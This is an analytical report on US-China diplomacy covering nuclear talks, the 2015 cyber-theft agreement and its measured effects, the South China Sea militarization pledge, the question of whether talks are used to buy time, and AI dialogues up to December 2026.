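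On 25 November, Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov said that diplomats would continue the work but that no three-way consultations on nuclear risks were planned yet, according to the Russian news site Life.ru. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

A remark Trump made on the morning of the Shenzhen summit may matter more than the declaration. He told Fox News that when he asked the Chinese to stop building nuclear weapons, they replied, "okay, we'll [stop], but will you reduce your nuclear weapons by 2,000 weapons?" He added that this would be hard for him. If his account is accurate, Beijing has put a number on its demand for deep cuts. After such a cut, the United States would still have more than 3,000 warheads, about five times as many as China. But the only evidence is a television interview, and Trump may have been paraphrasing loosely.

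Xi called for the complete destruction of nuclear weapons "over time", which is an old Chinese position. He also left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will discuss arms control. He may have been signalling flexibility, or he may simply have wanted to be a gracious host. The omission will mean more if Chinese diplomats also leave the condition out when the dialogue begins.

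Chinese commentary on the summit was more positive than most Western commentary. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai described the summit as "constructive coordination among major powers" in Global Times' *Historic China-Russia-US summit helps lay the groundwork for global stability* (2026). Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, told AP that the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained talks.

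### Whether a state that is catching up can agree to anything

A weaker nuclear power has little reason to accept limits while it is still building up its arsenal, because they would preserve its rival's lead. The Soviet Union signed its first agreement limiting long-range missiles in 1972, after it had overtaken the United States in land-based missiles. China had probably finished the tests it needed most by the time it signed the nuclear test ban. On this view, Beijing will refuse limits until it has the force it wants, and American negotiators can do little to hurry it.

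China is far behind the United States in warheads, but Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 it had more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. Many of those launchers are silos that may be empty, and the United States also has many more warheads on submarines. Neither government has proposed a limit on silos, but Beijing might find one easier to accept than a limit on warheads, and satellites could count the silos without inspectors.

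Supporters of smaller steps reply that the two sides can discuss notification and doctrine before numbers. Witherspoon and colleagues think limits are out of reach in the short term, but point to a collection of essays in which 12 American and Chinese experts almost unanimously supported confidence-building measures. Advance notice of a missile's launch time and landing area does not reveal where China hides its missiles, so China can give it without making its force easier to destroy.

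The record supports this reply more for launch notification than for doctrine. China has had a formal missile-launch notification agreement with Russia since 2009, and it notified the United States of its 2024 missile test without one. Talks on doctrine soon return to no first use, which Beijing treats as the natural starting point and Washington does not want to accept. These talks can still be useful, as the years spent discussing the word "deterrence" showed, but they are slow and depend on regular meetings.

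The argument about catching up also cannot explain why Beijing refused to continue the talks in 2024, since discussing ways to reduce risk would not have required it to give up any warheads. Beijing's own explanation was political, which fits its launch-notice agreement with Russia, a friendly government. Russia also has such an agreement with the United States, so only the United States and China lack one with each other. The new dialogue could try to fill that gap first, now that relations are better than in 2024. If Beijing still refused, neither its smaller arsenal nor its need for secrecy would be a convincing reason.

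## The 2015 agreement on commercial cyber theft

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made an agreement on commercial cyber theft. It is the best-measured promise in the US-China record because private security firms were already counting break-ins, although hackers can stay in a company's network for years before anyone notices. Successful break-ins by Chinese groups fell by about 90 per cent in two years, but most of the fall came before the agreement.

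### What the presidents promised

According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), the two governments agreed not to "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets or other business information with the aim of giving companies a commercial advantage. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with hacking cases, hold a ministerial dialogue twice a year, and set up a hotline for disputes over those requests.

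The promise did not cover ordinary espionage. A Chinese agency could steal an engine design for the air force without breaking the promise, but not pass the design to an airliner manufacturer. The promise also would not have covered the huge theft of personnel records from the US government's Office of Personnel Management, which American officials had blamed on China in June 2015. The sanctions Washington was preparing that summer did not cover the theft either, because officials considered it traditional intelligence work, according to CIO's *U.S. readies sanctions against China for cyber-spying* (2015).

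The presidents described the promise differently. In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama limited it to theft "for commercial advantage". Xi left those words out and spoke of "online theft of intellectual properties" in general. Days earlier, he had called hacking government networks a crime. Taken literally, Xi's version banned more than Obama's. But Xi was describing crimes for the police to solve, and he denied that his government had ever committed them.

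The distinction between commercial and ordinary spying came from the United States. In June 2014 Li Baodong, a Chinese vice foreign minister, dismissed it as a double standard, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, had shown that American agencies broke into the network of Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company. The US government replied that it did not pass the information it took to American firms. *Xi's First State Visit to US* (Glaser and Vitello, 2016) reports that some Chinese analysts privately criticised Xi for accepting the distinction.

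### From the indictments to the summit

On 19 May 2014 the United States announced charges against five officers of the PLA's Unit 61398, its first against state hackers. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* lists five companies and a trade union as victims. One officer allegedly stole pipe designs from Westinghouse while it was building four reactors in China and negotiating with a Chinese state company. Another allegedly took cost figures and lawyers' messages from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld during a trade dispute. The unit allegedly assigned a third officer to build a "secret" database about the steel industry for a state company.

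In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), a spokesman said the US charges rested on fabricated facts and called China a victim of American hacking. He also announced that China was suspending the cyber working group, where the two governments discussed such complaints.

In April 2015 Obama gave himself the power to impose sanctions over hacking. At the end of August *The Washington Post* reported that the White House was preparing a list of Chinese targets for sanctions, and Susan Rice, the national security adviser, apparently warned Beijing that the issue would spoil Xi's state visit. Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Politburo member in charge of the police and courts, to Washington on 9 September. Hackett (2015) reported that a week later the administration seemed to have shelved sanctions until after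 the visit.

China also arrested a handful of hackers. Glaser and Vitello write that Beijing linked them to the theft of personnel records, while Krebs on Security (2015) cites a report that US officials had identified them as having stolen commercial secrets. The two accounts may describe different arrests. Beijing made the 2015 promise under threat of sanctions and with a summit at stake, much as it had made its missile pledges in the 1990s.

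### What FireEye counted

The most detailed measurement is *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye. It reviewed activity from early 2013 to mid-2016 by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. It counted 262 "compromises", or successful remote entries into a victim's network, of which 182 were on American networks and 80 were on networks in other countries.

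FireEye also graphed the number of active compromises each month. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) and FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) give figures for four points on the graph.

| Month | What was happening | Active compromises |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | Peak, according to MIT Technology Review | Just over 70 |
| April 2014 | Last full month before the indictments | More than 70 |
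| Start of September 2015 | Three weeks before the promise | 10 |
| May 2016 | Eight months after the promise | Fewer than 5 |

These monthly figures probably include ongoing break-ins as well as new ones, because at 70 new compromises a month FireEye would have passed its total of 262 within four months. The count could therefore have fallen partly because victims were removing hackers sooner.

FireEye's data came from its investigations for clients, its monitoring service and its detection products. The data left out hackers who escaped detection, companies that used other security firms, and groups that FireEye had not yet linked to China. The count also includes every successful break-in that FireEye detected, whether or not it would have violated the promise. FireEye noted that hackers often took things with both military and commercial uses, such as navigation technology, and that nobody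 could classify such a theft without knowing who used the data.

FireEye had little commercial reason to report a decline in Chinese hacking, because it sold protection against it. When the company announced in August 2016 that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, its executives blamed the decline.

### Other assessments from 2015 to 2018

CrowdStrike, a rival of FireEye, reached a gloomier conclusion in October 2015. It said hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to enter five American technology companies and two drug companies within three weeks of the agreement, beginning the day after it was made (Menn 2015, *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact*). CrowdStrike's software blocked all the attempts. FireEye counted only successful intrusions, so both firms could be right.

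American officials disagreed at first about whether Chinese hacking had declined. In November 2015 the counterintelligence chief, Bill Evanina, said he had seen "no indication" of a change, while unnamed officials told *The Washington Post* that the PLA had cut back. By the summer of 2016 the heads of the National Security Agency and the CIA had both said they were seeing less hacking from China.

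Some groups seem to have changed targets. Kurt Baumgartner, a researcher at the Russian firm Kaspersky Lab, told Reuters (2016) that Chinese-speaking groups had sharply increased their espionage against Russia since late 2015 and had new targets in India, Japan and South Korea. One group had apparently switched from attacking American energy companies to attacking Russian government offices.

Assessments had worsened by 2018. CrowdStrike (2018) ranked China as the most active state hacker in the first half of that year, with drug, biotechnology and mining companies among its targets. The ranking was based on CrowdStrike's own customers and again covered attempts. In March, a report from the US Trade Representative's office, quoted by McClatchy (2018), said that Chinese hacking of American companies "persists and continues to evolve". But most of the thefts it detailed took place before 2015,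 as The Strategist pointed out, so the report is weaker evidence of a relapse than the quotation suggests.

### Why the break-ins fell

The promise cannot have started the decline, because about nine-tenths of the decline between the peak and May 2016 had happened by the beginning of September 2015, according to FireEye's figures. Daniel McWhorter, a FireEye vice-president, thought Beijing found the agreement feasible because it had already changed direction. China probably signed the nuclear test ban at a similarly convenient time. Xi's coming visit may still have caused the last part of the decline, because FireEye saw a further dip before it and suspected that Beijing wanted to avoid bad publicity.

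The threat of sanctions also came too late to have started the decline in hacking, which began almost a year before Obama signed his order in April 2015. The threat explains Xi's promise better than it explains the decline.

The indictments fit the timing much better, since they came in May 2014 and the decline began in the middle of that year. Wittes (2015), in *Maybe Those Chinese Cyber Espionage Indictments Weren't So Dumb*, quotes a *Washington Post* account based on current and former American officials. They said that PLA leaders afterwards reviewed the army's hacking with Xi's approval and cracked down on officers who were selling stolen information to companies on the side. The officials had some incentive to credit their own government's policy, but their account is specific and matches the timing FireEye reported.

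Xi had his own reasons to stop such side business. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, argued that China was keeping the agreement because Xi wanted to modernise the PLA and reduce corruption. The army's main reorganisation came only in December 2015, too late to have started the decline in hacking, but Xi's anti-corruption campaign was under way by early 2013. The American indictments and the campaign probably worked together. Xi already had reason to stop officers from working for companies, and the Americans made it more embarrassing to leave the indicted officers alone by publicly identifying them.

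Part of the fall may also be an illusion. Officials told the *Post* in 2015 that China's civilian spy agency, the Ministry of State Security, was still stealing commercial secrets. CrowdStrike co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch said in CyberScoop's *DOJ indictment spotlights China's civilian intel agency* that the ministry's hackers were more professional than the PLA's. That presumably made them harder to catch. A *New York Times* passage reproduced by China Digital Times (2016) adds that intelligence agencies could more easily claim to be collecting national-security secrets.

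Later charges support this explanation. In December 2018 the United States indicted two men, whom it linked to the ministry, for a campaign of intrusions that allegedly lasted twelve years. If the charges are right, the campaign continued throughout the supposedly quiet period. The hackers allegedly broke into firms that manage other companies' computer systems, which could give them access to many clients at once. FireEye's count could therefore have fallen even if the amount of stolen data had not.

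FireEye saw a decline across the United States and 25 other countries, none of which had a promise from China in mid-2014. This suggests causes inside China, including pressure on the PLA as a whole. But FireEye did not publish separate trends for American and foreign victims, so the comparison between them is only partial, and Baumgartner's findings suggest that some hackers simply moved.

The PLA probably cut back its commercial hacking under pressure from Washington and Xi, while more careful hackers in the civilian ministry carried on. The promise may have discouraged the PLA from resuming for a year or two. It also gave Washington a standard to hold Beijing to, and the G20, a group of major economies, adopted similar wording in November 2015.

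### Proving a violation

To prove that Beijing had broken its promise, Washington would have to show four things, each harder to prove than the one before: that hackers had stolen business secrets, that they worked from China, that the Chinese government had directed or knowingly supported them, and that the government meant to help a company.

Investigators infer a hacker's location from clues such as the language settings in malicious software and the hacker's working hours. FireEye said it never had a "smoking gun" and had to gather evidence over time, since a careful hacker could plant false clues. Members of Unit 61398 were unusually careless and had logged in to their own Facebook and Twitter accounts through the army's hacking network.

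Government direction is less visible. FireEye's 72 groups included soldiers, contractors, criminals and patriotic volunteers, and FireEye doubted that the state controlled them all equally. The word "knowingly" in the agreement also lets a government say it did not know what a contractor did. In March 2025 the Department of Justice charged Chinese contract hackers and police officers, and all the defendants remained at large.

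The last step, showing intent to help a company, usually requires knowing who received the secrets. Greg Austin of the EastWest Institute, a think tank, noted that about 400 Chinese firms fit the indictment's description of who might have benefited from the SolarWorld theft. The law firm Akin Gump warned in *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain* that even when American agencies know who received the secrets, they may not want to reveal how they found out.

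The agreement provided no inspectors or neutral body to judge evidence of violations. Xi said the Americans could send their concerns through existing channels and China would take them seriously. In practice, the Americans had to give their evidence to the government they suspected, which could then learn how its hackers had been caught.

### How the restraint wore off

Experts interviewed by Geller said Chinese hacking returned to its earlier pace as trade tensions rose after Donald Trump's election. For a time American officials avoided saying China had broken the agreement. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the agreement's bounds.

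Beijing denies that there was a relapse. In June 2016 a foreign ministry spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, said that China opposed commercial cyber-espionage "in all forms", according to Carrier Management (2016). Beijing gave much the same answer to American charges in later years.

Christopher Porter of FireEye told Geller that the agreement had "definitely worked", but that its rule was narrow and Beijing got around it. The trade war may have removed a reason for restraint, as a quarrel over Taiwan has done for military talks. But the civilian ministry was also taking over work from the PLA in those years, and hacking might have increased again without a trade war. The published figures are too incomplete to separate the two causes.

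Washington responded with more indictments, which seem to have achieved less than the first. Jack Goldsmith, a former senior Justice Department lawyer, and Robert Williams of Yale called the policy "a magnificent failure" in deterring other countries, according to FCW's *DOJ official says 'name and shame' is one piece of the puzzle* (2019). Most of the defendants live in China and will probably never face an American court. The 2014 charges may have worked better because they exposed officers whom Xi wanted to discipline anyway. He had less reason to punish civilian spies who were following orders.

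### The hotline and the ministerial dialogue

The ministerial dialogue began well. In Washington in December 2015, the two sides agreed on guidelines for requesting help, planned joint exercises and settled procedures for the hotline. China's state news agency also reported that criminals, not the Chinese state, had stolen the American personnel records. The US government did not say whether this was true.

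The ministers' delegations met again in Beijing in June 2016, and the hotline was in place that year. Suzanne Spaulding, who led the American delegation there, said her side repeated in every conversation that it was watching China's conduct. After a third round that December, the Trump administration replaced the dialogue with a broader one on law enforcement and cybersecurity. The two governments reaffirmed the 2015 promise and the hotline at the new dialogue in October 2017, but there is no public record of it meeting again.

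The hotline had a narrow purpose. An American official could use it to complain that Chinese police had ignored a request for evidence, but it was not designed for a cyberattack that threatened to start a war. There is no publicly known case of it settling a dispute.

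## Whether talks were used to buy time

In September 2015 Washington put off sanctions over Chinese hacking until after Xi Jinping's state visit. Some American critics see such delays as part of a wider pattern in which Beijing uses talks to avoid penalties without changing its behavior, and many in Beijing suspect Washington of much the same.

### The delay argument

The argument applies to a state that is growing stronger and so benefits from delay. Suppose a government needs two years to finish a chain of bases, and its rival is ready to impose sanctions in six months. If the rival postpones the sanctions by six months for each of three promising meetings, the bases will be finished when the sanctions begin. The sanctions might have stopped construction if they had been imposed on time, but by then they can only punish the government for it.

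On this view, American officials also avoid anything that might spoil a coming summit. Afterwards they need results to show for it, so they may make more concessions. This can happen even if Chinese diplomats aren't lying, because the pressure comes from the American side's own wish for a success.

Mike Gallagher (2023), then the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wrote that the Biden administration was reviving "zombie engagement", an approach that had failed for 30 years. His examples included Obama's hope that Xi would not militarise islands in the South China Sea, and the 2015 cyber agreement. "We give up the farm simply to get to the negotiating table," he complained (quoted in Larison, *Gallagher's Zombie Militarism*, 2023). In *The False Case for Cooperation With China* (2025), ITIF asks why the United States should be the "desperate suitor" and argues that if an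 issue matters to China, Beijing should be the one offering concessions.

Gallagher and Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, object in their essay *No Substitute for Victory* that "managing" the competition puts processes ahead of outcomes. Rush Doshi, who had worked on China in the Biden White House, replied that their more aggressive approach would make conflict much more likely, according to ChinaTalk's *What's the Endgame for US-China?*. Larison thinks the sanctions and military build-ups Gallagher wants have failed whenever Washington has tried them. If a penalty would not have worked, little is lost when talks delay it.

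### Four reasons to keep talking

The political scientist Fred Iklé used the term *side effects* for results of talks other than an agreement. *Diplomatic Negotiation*, a Leiden University thesis, gives two of Iklé's examples: a government can negotiate to gain time to prepare for war, or to delay an opponent's attack until the opponent no longer finds it attractive. Min's *Words of War* calls talks "insincere" when a government uses them mainly for side effects. Min adds that failure alone doesn't make talks insincere, since people who want an agreement often fail to reach one.

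A government accused of playing for time may be doing one of four things. It is *stalling* if it talks to delay something the other side would otherwise do. It is *indifferent* if it doesn't much care whether the talks succeed and would act the same way without them. It is *bargaining over terms* if it wants an agreement but is holding out for a better one. It is *signaling goodwill* if it finds a friendly meeting useful whatever happens to the agenda.

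| Purpose | Did the builder's pace change? | Did the other side hold back because of the talks? | Did specific offers get an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalling | No, or it sped up | Yes, it shelved a measure it was ready to take | Vague answers that keep hopes alive |
| Indifference | No | Little or nothing | Often none |
| Bargaining over price | Yes, once the terms were good enough | Perhaps, as part of a trade | Counter-offers and conditions |
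| Signalling goodwill | No, or only around the meeting | Perhaps briefly | Warm general statements |

Continuing to build weapons during talks does not prove that a government is stalling, because a government indifferent to the talks would do the same. An accuser also has to show that the other side had a measure ready and shelved it because of the talks. Even then, the government that kept building might have benefited from the delay without having sought it.

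By these tests, the missile and nuclear export talks were mostly bargaining, since China cancelled valuable sales when Washington offered enough. The talks on nuclear weapons look more like indifference, because China's arsenal grew during them but the United States is not known to have delayed any programme on their account. The 2015 cyber agreement is mixed. Xi's promise helped to delay sanctions, but most of the fall in break-ins came before the agreement.

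Beijing's habit of breaking off talks also counts against the delay argument, because a government that relied on talks to hold off penalties would want to keep them going. Morris and Marcrum describe a different kind of stalling, in which Beijing uses hotlines during a crisis to delay until it has the most leverage. That could happen, but if Beijing doesn't answer, the caller has little reason to wait.

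### What Xi said about the Spratly Islands

The Spratly Islands, which China calls the Nansha Islands, lie in the southern part of the South China Sea. China, Vietnam, the Philippines and others claim some or all of them. By mid-2015 China had turned seven reefs there into artificial islands.

On 25 September 2015 Obama told reporters at the White House that he had raised his concerns about the "militarization of disputed areas". Xi then said that Chinese construction in the Nansha Islands did not "target or impact any country", and that "China does not intend to pursue militarization", according to the White House transcript. *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* (Congressional Research Service, 2015) reports that the remark surprised many American officials, who were not sure what it meant. The two governments published identical, negotiated wording on cyber security, but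 not on the South China Sea.

*Xi Jinping and President Barack Obama of the US Jointly Meet* (2015), the Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary of the press conference, has a paragraph on the South China Sea but omits the sentence on militarization. Xinhua put that sentence in the headline of *China not to pursue militarization of Nansha Islands in South China Sea* (2015), so Beijing was not hiding it. But the ministry's omission suggests that Chinese diplomats did not consider it one of the summit's agreed results.

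Xi's phrase "does not intend" stated an aim without setting a limit, much like the "intends to observe" that Chinese negotiators had insisted on in the 1991 missile talks. Nobody defined "militarization" either. Paal (2016) asked in *Obama Tests China's Xi on South China Sea* whether the threshold was fighter aircraft, missiles, amphibious forces or something else. Military personnel already occupied the islands. China had also been building airstrips on three of them that could take any aircraft in its air force, according to The Diplomat's *It's Official* (2016). Xi's statement was wrong when he made it if a military runway counted as militarization, but if only weapons counted, China could build as many hangars and missile shelters as it wanted without breaking its word.

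The two governments soon interpreted this differently. A week after the summit, Daniel Russel, an American assistant secretary of state, said Washington would discuss with China how to ensure that China was "in no way militarizing" the islands. In February 2016 the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that China's defence facilities there were limited and necessary and had nothing to do with militarisation, according to a report that Erickson reproduces in *Tensions Ramp Up as China Deploys Missiles*.

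That same month, many Americans said Xi had broken his word when China put anti-aircraft missiles on an island in the Paracels. Paal points out that they were mistaken, because Xi had spoken only of the Spratlys. The Paracels are a separate group farther north, which China has controlled since 1974.

### What China built, and what Washington put off

| Date | China in the Spratlys | United States |
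|---|---|---|
| May to June 2015 | Says it will soon finish making land and start on facilities | Defence secretary asks for patrol options |
| September 2015 | Xi makes his statement | White House has still not approved a patrol |
| October 2015 | Building continues | First patrol close to the new islands |
| Late 2015 to early 2016 | Stops making land; finishes its four smaller outposts | Second patrol slips past the end of the year |
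| Early 2017 | Has 24 hardened shelters, probably for missile launchers, on the three largest islands | Pentagon turns down navy requests for patrols |
| By May 2018 | Has missiles on the three largest islands | Withdraws China's invitation to a naval exercise |

Xi's statement does not seem to have changed the pace of the work. China stopped making land in late 2015, but its foreign ministry had already said on 16 June, three months before the summit, that dredging would end within days and building would follow, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Land Reclamation in the South China Sea*. China then built roughly what it had said it would. By 2017 the Pentagon expected the islands to have room for three regiments of fighters, as the South China Morning Post's *China builds fighter hangars and fixed weapons* reports.

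The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI), an American project that studies satellite images, found that China was building new missile shelters and radar while it negotiated with its neighbours over principles for managing the disputes (AMTI 2017). AMTI later reported that deployments on the three largest islands, including missiles, had followed the pattern of China's main base in the Paracels. In 2023 and 2024 China added sites that were probably for electronic warfare or surveillance, according to AMTI's *China's Spratly ISR and EW Upgrades*. Putting missiles on the islands was "militarization" in any ordinary sense of the word, contrary to Xi's assurance, though Beijing still calls such facilities defensive.

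The American measure most clearly at stake was a patrol within 12 nautical miles of the new islands. A state can claim a territorial sea of that width around a natural island, but not around one it has built on a submerged reef. Sailing through would show that the US Navy did not accept such a claim. Ash Carter, the defence secretary, asked for options in spring 2015, and by mid-May the Pentagon was considering sending ships and aircraft, according to Reuters. A Pentagon official told the Senate in September that the last patrol that close to any of these reefs had been in 2012, Breaking Defense reported.

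The White House held the patrol back for more than five months. On the day of Xi's statement, Eizenstat, a member of a Pentagon advisory board, wrote in an email that the patrol was "being held-up at the highest levels of the White House" (Washington Free Beacon's *Defense Board*). A week later, American officials were leaning heavily towards going ahead with it, according to De Luce and McLeary (2015). The destroyer *Lassen* carried out the patrol on 27 October, 32 days after Xi spoke.

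More than four months of the delay came before the statement, so the statement cannot have caused most of it, though the approaching state visit may have. Another reason, according to a report carried by Lincoln Daily News, was that officials wanted the patrol to challenge only the 12-mile limits and not China's claim to the islands themselves. The Obama administration stayed cautious afterwards. Naval commanders had hoped for another patrol in December, but officials put it off while they weighed the risk of tension with Beijing, according to The Express Tribune's *Another US patrol in South China Sea unlikely this year*.

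An earlier patrol probably would not have stopped the construction. Eizenstat's email also said that officials expected China to militarise the islands eventually and thought there was "little the US can do to stop that". A naval patrol can contest a legal claim but cannot physically prevent construction. Sanctions on the construction companies might have been more effective. Washington imposed some in August 2020, when the bases had been in use for years, but there is no sign that it was about to do so in 2015.

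Xi's statement therefore looks more like a goodwill gesture than a successful attempt to buy time. It was vague, it surprised the people it was meant to reassure, and it delayed the patrols by a month at most. He may have hoped for more. Soon after the summit, Page wrote in The Wall Street Journal that if Xi had wanted to discourage the patrols, he had not succeeded.

### The case that Washington missed an offer

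Stapleton Roy, a former American ambassador to China, blames Washington for what followed. He thinks Xi had made a reasonable proposal and Obama missed the chance to build on it, according to *Has China Won?* by the Singaporean former diplomat Kishore Mahbubani (passage reproduced on Wenxuecity, a Chinese-language website). In Roy's account, the US Navy stepped up its patrols instead, and China responded by militarising the islands. Bloomberg's *U.S. Rivalry With China Heats Up Over Vital Asia Shipping Lane* (2015) similarly said the *Lassen* patrol had given Xi a pretext to speed up.

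The missiles arrived after the patrols began, which fits Roy's account, and Chinese spokespeople alluded to the patrols when asked about the missiles in the Paracels. But China had announced its building programme and added the airstrips before the first patrol.

China did not slow its building in the South China Sea when the US paused its patrols there in early 2017. The Pentagon turned down navy requests for new patrols, possibly to protect President Trump's first meeting with Xi that April and then to get Chinese help with North Korea, according to The Diplomat's *US Freedom of Navigation Challenges in South China Sea on Hold* (2017). AMTI's satellite images show that China kept building missile shelters that spring. This is only a rough test, because the pause was short and China may already have committed itself to the work. A longer pause might have had more effect.

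Paal thought both governments faced a *security dilemma*, in which each sees its own moves as defensive and the other's as threatening. While Americans were questioning Xi's sincerity, Washington was gaining access to five Philippine air bases, including one on the island with the airstrip nearest to the Chinese outposts. Paal suggested that China refrain from building new islands or forcing its neighbours off theirs, and that the United States send fewer new forces in return. Each side could have used satellite photographs to check that the other was keeping to such a trade, but could not have checked a statement of intentions that way.

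### What governments pay for meetings

Gallagher's complaint that Washington makes concessions just to hold talks has some support. If the Pentagon stopped the patrols in 2017 for the summit, it gave something up before the talks had produced anything. Delaying the cyber sanctions in 2015 was a better deal, because Washington got a written promise during the visit and could still have imposed them afterwards.

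Beijing has also made concessions to get meetings. In 1997 President Jiang Zemin gave up nuclear contracts with Iran largely because he wanted a successful summit in Washington. ITIF thinks Beijing ought to make this kind of concession, and Jiang made it when he was the one who needed the meeting. What is conceded for a meeting seems to depend on which side wants it more at the time, and that has not always been Washington.

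A 2026 commentary from CNAS, an American think tank, treats the October 2025 summit in Busan, South Korea, as an example of the "engagement illusion". Trump had threatened sweeping controls on software exports. He dropped the threat and agreed to freeze new trade penalties for a year in return for non-binding promises from China. But by CNAS's own account, the United States held back because Beijing had restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many American manufacturers need. Busan was therefore a hard bargain made under pressure, rather than a case of talks restraining Washington.

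Trump and Xi had met three more times by late November 2026. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar, told Reuters that Xi had achieved the party's goal, "to keep dragging things out and keep talking" (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, AsiaOne, 2026). China was on course to buy the soybeans it had promised for the year, but had bought only a fraction of the other farm goods it had promised. Its rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025.

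Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, described the slow delivery as deliberate. The Chinese had "learned their lesson", he said, and would keep their promises step by step. Holding something back gives Beijing leverage if Washington takes a harder line. This is bargaining, but to an American farmer waiting for orders it may look like stalling. Quantities and dates can help distinguish the two, because a government that is bargaining should deliver more when the other side delivers, rather than find a new reason to wait, as a stalling one would.

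### Chinese suspicions of American talks

Chinese critics suspect that Washington talks to gather intelligence, preserve its lead, or keep Beijing calm while it tightens controls on technology. According to China Books Review, some Chinese scholars and officials also saw engagement as a trap to let in Western ideas. Gallagher unintentionally supports their view when he writes that Washington pursued economic engagement on the theory that growth would lead to political liberalisation. The Communist Party could reasonably regard that as a threat.

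Washington has used talks for purposes other than reaching an agreement. Min describes how, in the 1970s, several of its NATO allies wanted to cut their forces, which would have left the United States with more of the burden of defending Western Europe. To stall them, Washington proposed negotiating the reductions with the Soviet bloc instead, and both superpowers meant the talks to drag on. The allies largely kept up their military spending in the meantime.

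The charge that American officials used talks to gather intelligence is partly true, since they openly wanted to learn more about Chinese forces through nuclear talks. But they learned little from the 2023 meeting, and there is no sign that they got any warning of China's missile silos from the unofficial dialogues.

Washington's 2020 proposal for three-way nuclear talks fits the suspicion that it wants to freeze its lead, but China refused, so the proposal bought Washington no time. It may have had the side effect of making China look at fault. Min notes that governments sometimes make offers they expect a rival to reject, so that the rival takes the blame. The American envoy was probably trying to shift blame to China when he photographed empty seats with Chinese flags in front of them.

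The complaint about technology controls has the most evidence. At the 2015 press conference Xi asked the United States to ease its export controls on civilian high technology and to recognise China as a market economy. Washington never granted that status, and it tightened the controls for much of the next decade. It imposed broad limits on chip sales to China in October 2022, five weeks before Biden and Xi met in Indonesia, and extended them in October 2023, four weeks before their San Francisco summit. A further rule on AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

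These dates show that Washington did not slow its controls for the talks. It was also fairly open about restricting China and talking to it at the same time. *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis and Hsia, 2026) describes this approach as strategic competition "with an eye toward coexistence". The controls have not only tightened, though. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group listed an easing of the technology embargo among China's gains from the 2026 summits.

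To show that Washington was stalling, Chinese critics would also need a case in which Beijing held back because of the talks. In July 2023, as high-level visits were resuming, Beijing announced export controls on two metals used to make chips, so the talks had evidently not restrained it much. The chip rule of November 2026 may provide a better test. Beijing has vowed to retaliate against such curbs, but Xi is due to meet Trump again in Florida in December, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January. If Beijing waits to protect the meeting and gets nothing for waiting, Chinese critics will have a good example for their own argument that Washington uses talks to stall.

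## The AI talks from 2023 to December 2026

The two governments have tried twice to hold regular talks on AI. The first attempt, under President Biden, ended after one meeting. The second began when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. By early December it had led to promises of a dialogue and an alert line for AI incidents, and to an American claim about military AI that Beijing has not publicly confirmed.

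### One meeting in Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI at their summit near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials took six months to arrange the first meeting, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

The two governments sent different kinds of officials. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which included senior officials working on AI safety and sensitive technologies. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, supported by officials from the science and industry ministries, the planning commission and the internet regulator. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as a way to steady relations, as it had once seen climate talks, and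 that Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

The readouts fit that inference. Washington called the talks "candid and constructive" and said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. Chinese officials also wanted the United Nations to have the main role in governing AI, which the Americans did not endorse. As in the military talks, the Americans wanted to discuss risks, while the Chinese also wanted to discuss American policy.

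Both sides said they were interested in continuing and later agreed to a second round, but it never took place. Neither government is known to have explained why. Lack of time was probably part of the reason, since Biden had only eight months left in office after Geneva. The Trump administration was lukewarm about safety talks, and most of its bargaining with Beijing over AI concerned chips and computing power. American arms sales to Taiwan are a less likely reason, because Beijing suspended nuclear talks over them in July 2024 but did not publicly extend the suspension to AI. The Geneva meeting had also given officials no joint task to finish, so the new administration could let the talks lapse without breaking any promise.

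### Human control over nuclear weapons

Biden met Xi for the last time as president in Lima in November 2024. The White House said the two leaders had "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two countries' leaders had formally agreed that AI should not make such decisions by itself.

The statement covers only the final decision. A military could honour it and still let an AI system interpret radar signals, choose targets or recommend a launch. Suppose a president has ten minutes to respond, and a system reports with 97% confidence that missiles are on the way. The president would still control the decision, but might have no practical way to question the evidence. The two governments did not say how much human judgment the statement requires, and neither can inspect the other's nuclear command systems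 to check compliance.

The promise probably didn't change either government's plans. The Pentagon had already adopted a similar policy in 2022, and neither country is known to have intended to let a machine order a nuclear strike. The promise was easy to make, like the 1998 pledge not to aim missiles at each other. But it showed that the two presidents could agree on a sentence about military AI even while nuclear talks were suspended.

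### Why Washington returned to the talks

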